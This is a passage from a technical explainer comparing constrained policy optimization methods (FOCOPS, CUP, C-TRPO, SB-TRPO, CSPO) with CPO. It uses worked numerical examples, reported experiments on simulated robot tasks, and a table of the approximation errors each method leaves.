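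"First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space" justifies this rule by assuming that the new policy's average cost advantage is zero, as if the update didn't change the cost, whereas CPO predicts that change to first order. FOCOPS thus avoids linearising the constraint partly because it does not require each update to satisfy one. The multiplier $\nu$ can lag behind the policy, as in primal-dual methods.

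A fixed $\lambda$ doesn't enforce the trust region either. The move from 50% to 79% has a KL divergence of 0.18, nine times the target of 0.02 that *SB-TRPO* lists for FOCOPS in its experiments. FOCOPS therefore ignores any sampled state whose divergence exceeds $\delta$ and stops training once the average exceeds $\delta$. Both checks use the true KL divergence, so they avoid the error from the quadratic approximation.

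In six tasks where simulated robots had to walk under a speed limit, FOCOPS earned more reward than CPO, by between 10% and more than 100%. But CPO's average cost ended under the limit in all six, while FOCOPS's ended over it in two, by 0.2% and 3%. Removing the Taylor and solver errors therefore didn't improve compliance here. Those errors may have reduced CPO's reward, for instance by shortening its steps, but the algorithms also differ in other ways that could explain the gap.

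### CUP: a projection without a matrix

Constrained Update Projection (CUP), published in 2022, keeps PCPO's two stages but computes both with ordinary gradient steps. The first stage raises the surrogate reward. The second minimises the KL divergence from the resulting policy plus a multiplier $\nu$ times the surrogate cost. CUP recomputes the surrogate as the network changes, so the projection doesn't depend on a single linearisation of the cost constraint or on $H^{-1}b$. Like FOCOPS, CUP adjusts $\nu$ gradually, and its gradient steps may stop before reaching the solution. CUP also derives its surrogates from performance bounds designed for generalised advantage estimation.

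In the *SB-TRPO* experiments with a cost limit of zero, FOCOPS and CUP earned more reward than CPO in all seven tasks but also had higher costs in each. In a task where a point robot had to reach a goal among hazards, the average cost was 9 for CPO, 88 for FOCOPS and 110 for CUP. A gradually adjusted Lagrange multiplier is particularly unsuitable for a cost limit of zero. It started at 0.001 for both methods, and it can rise but never fall because no policy can have a cost below zero.

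### C-TRPO: a barrier inside the trust region

Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025), in *Embedding Safety into RL*, observe that CPO tends to oscillate around the cost limit with high overshoot. They attribute this to noisy estimates of the cost advantage and to the constraint affecting the step only when the policy is near its limit. In the running example, cost affects CPO's step only when the slack is below 0.1. A policy with 0.11 of slack therefore takes the full TRPO step and ends only 0.01 from the limit, even if the linear prediction is exact.

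Their method, Constrained Trust Region Policy Optimization (C-TRPO), makes cost part of the distance that the trust region limits. Let $m=-c$ be the current slack and $u$ the surrogate change in cost. The new trust region is

$$\bar D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_k)+\beta\Big[u+(m-u)\log\frac{m-u}{m}\Big]\le\delta,$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the barrier. The bracket is zero when the cost doesn't change and grows as the policy approaches its limit. If $u$ exceeds $m$, the distance is defined as infinite.

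Near the current policy, the bracket is approximately $u^2/2m$. The program therefore replaces $H$ with

$$H+\frac{\beta}{m}\,bb^{\top}$$

and takes an ordinary TRPO step. With $\beta=1$ and 0.05 of slack, the first diagonal entry of the example's matrix rises from 4 to 84. The step becomes $(0.003,\,0.138)$, which uses only 0.007 of the slack and has a predicted reward gain of 0.145, compared with CPO's 0.182. With 0.11 of slack, C-TRPO would use 0.013, where CPO would use 0.1.

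C-TRPO is still subject to the errors covered so far, because it relies on the surrogate cost, linearises the reward, uses a quadratic trust region, solves for the step with conjugate gradient and backtracks. With the curved cost $2x+3y^2$, its full step would raise the cost by 0.064 and exceed the slack. The line search shortens the step to 0.512 of its length, the same fraction as for CPO. The policy then ends 0.032 under the limit, compared with 0.011 for CPO, but its predicted gain is 0.074, compared with 0.093 for CPO.

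The quadratic approximation also weakens the claim that the trust region contains only safe policies. A policy at the limit has a barrier value of $m$, but the quadratic gives only $m/2$. In the example, when the slack is below about 0.02, the approximated region extends past the linearised limit. A barrier built from $-\log x$ instead of $x\log x$ would prevent this, because its quadratic version limits each step to 14% of the slack at these settings. Milosevic and colleagues chose $x\log x$ because it performed better in their experiments. Their line search rejects any step whose sampled surrogate cost is over the limit, so the flaw should mostly reduce reward.

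If the policy exceeds the cost limit, C-TRPO switches to CPO's recovery step until the cost falls to a set fraction of the limit (80% in the experiments). This creates a temporary safety margin after each violation.

Across eight tasks, C-TRPO's average cost ended below the limit, while CPO's ended above it. C-TRPO also accumulated less violation during training and earned competitive reward. Ablations showed that both the barrier and the 80% rule reduced violations, so the change to the trust region accounts for only part of the improvement. The barrier doesn't help when the cost limit is zero, because there is never any slack, so C-TRPO then depends on its recovery step. In the zero-limit experiments in *SB-TRPO*, C-TRPO's average reward was negative in five of seven tasks, as was CPO's.

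### SB-TRPO: mixing two separate steps

SB-TRPO addresses the zero-limit case by reducing cost at every update without ignoring reward. It computes two steps with conjugate gradient: $\Delta_r$, the usual TRPO step for reward, and $\Delta_c$, which reduces cost as much as the trust region allows. It then mixes them:

$$\Delta=(1-\mu)\Delta_r+\mu\Delta_c.$$

The weight $\mu$ is the smallest one that achieves a chosen fraction $\beta$ of the largest predicted cost reduction. The main experiments use $\beta = 75\%$. If $\Delta_r$ already achieves that fraction, $\mu$ is zero. The quadratic trust region is convex and contains both steps, so it also contains their mixture.

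SB-TRPO mixes a reward step $\Delta_r$ and a cost step $\Delta_c$ because an ill-conditioned Fisher matrix makes the exact joint solution fragile. It calculates the mixing weight $\mu$ from $b^{\top}\Delta_r$ and $b^{\top}\Delta_c$, using the steps the solver returned. The mixture therefore meets its linearised cost target however early the solver stops, although an inaccurate $\Delta_c$ makes the target weaker. CPO could get similar protection by computing the cross term $r$ from its reward solve.

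This robustness can greatly reduce the reward. In the running example, $\Delta_r=(0.05,\,0.1)$ and $\Delta_c=(-0.071,\,0)$. Achieving 75% of the largest cost reduction requires $\mu=0.854$, which gives a step of $(-0.053,\,0.015)$ and lowers the predicted reward by 0.091. The exact solution with the same cost reduction is $(-0.053,\,0.094)$, which lowers the predicted reward by 0.013. The mixture uses 57% of the allowed KL, because a straight line between two points on the ellipse passes through its interior.

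Errors from the cost linearisation, the quadratic KL, the surrogate and sampling remain. SB-TRPO's line search checks the true KL on the batch and rejects any step that raises the surrogate cost. In the SB-TRPO paper's comparison of predicted and actual changes on the same samples, the cost prediction was accurate and the quadratic approximation usually overestimated the actual KL.

*SB-TRPO* reports a positive average reward for its method in all seven tasks. In the car circle task, SB-TRPO had a higher reward than CPO (7.5 against 0.96) and a lower cost (0.28 against 0.98). But in the four harder navigation tasks its cost was higher than CPO's, for example 18 against 9.3 when the point robot had to reach a goal. The comparison favoured SB-TRPO's solver, because it ran 50 conjugate gradient iterations while CPO and PCPO ran 15.

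The main version of SB-TRPO estimates advantages from recorded returns alone. Replacing these estimates with ones from a neural network, with $\beta$ unchanged, cut the share of violation-free episodes in the car goal task from 66% to 40%. Raising $\beta$ to 0.8 reversed most of this drop.

### CSPO: a penalty scaled by the cost gradient

*CSPO* keeps a gradually adjusted cost price but adds a correction that takes effect as soon as the policy exceeds its limit. It adds this penalty to the loss that training minimises:

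$$\frac{\alpha}{2}\,\frac{\max(0,\hat c(\theta))^2}{\|b\|^2},$$

where $\hat c(\theta)$ is the surrogate cost minus the limit and $\alpha$ sets the strength. At the current policy, the gradient of the penalty is $\alpha c\,b/\|b\|^2$. With $\alpha=1$, this is the length and direction of the $L^2$ projection from the current policy to the plane. For a given violation, the correction is therefore weaker where the cost is steep and a small step would be enough.

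The program adds the penalty gradient to the reward and cost-price gradients, then makes many small updates with an ordinary optimiser instead of taking that projection as a single step. The distance to the plane sets the strength of the correction but not how far the policy moves. Because the program recomputes $\hat c(\theta)$ after each update, it can respond to curvature that a single linearised step would miss.

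CSPO uses no Fisher matrix. It limits changes with the clipping rule from Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), under which the loss stops improving once an action's probability has moved by a set proportion. For cost, CSPO uses the higher of the clipped and unclipped estimates. With a 20% clipping limit, an update that halves the probability of a costly action is counted as reducing it by only 20%. CSPO also stops updating when the measured KL passes a threshold.

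The method depends heavily on the estimated length of the gradient $b$. If noise doubles that estimate, the correction is half as strong. *CSPO* acknowledges that noisy cost gradients, especially when costs are sparse, make the scaling less effective.

In nine tasks with a cost limit of 25, CSPO's average cost always ended below the limit. CPO's ended above it in at least four tasks, including one where a car had to press buttons and the cost ended at 33.3. This is weak evidence about CPO itself, because every method ran in OmniSafe, whose CPO code appears to contain the sign and unit errors described earlier. The comparison with PPO-Lagrangian, which ended above the limit in four of the nine tasks, is more informative because CSPO reduces to that method at $\alpha=0$.

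### Which errors each method leaves

All of these methods estimate the new policy's cost from the old policy's states and rely on finite samples. A margin can cover the resulting errors up to its own size, but the methods that avoid Taylor expansions do not remove them. In the table, "covered" means that the error remains but a large enough margin prevents it from causing a violation.

| Method | Cost linearisation | Quadratic KL | Solver | Surrogate gap | Sampling |
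|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO with cost shaping | Covered | Remains | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Canary | Covered | Remains | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| FOCOPS | Replaced by fitting error and a lagging price | Removed | Removed | Remains | Remains |
| CUP | Replaced by fitting error and a lagging price | Removed | Removed | Remains | Remains |
| C-TRPO | Remains, but steps use less slack | Remains | Remains | Remains | Remains |
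| SB-TRPO | Remains | Remains | Can't break the linearised cost target | Remains | Remains |
| CSPO | Reduced by many small updates | Removed | Removed | Remains | Remains |
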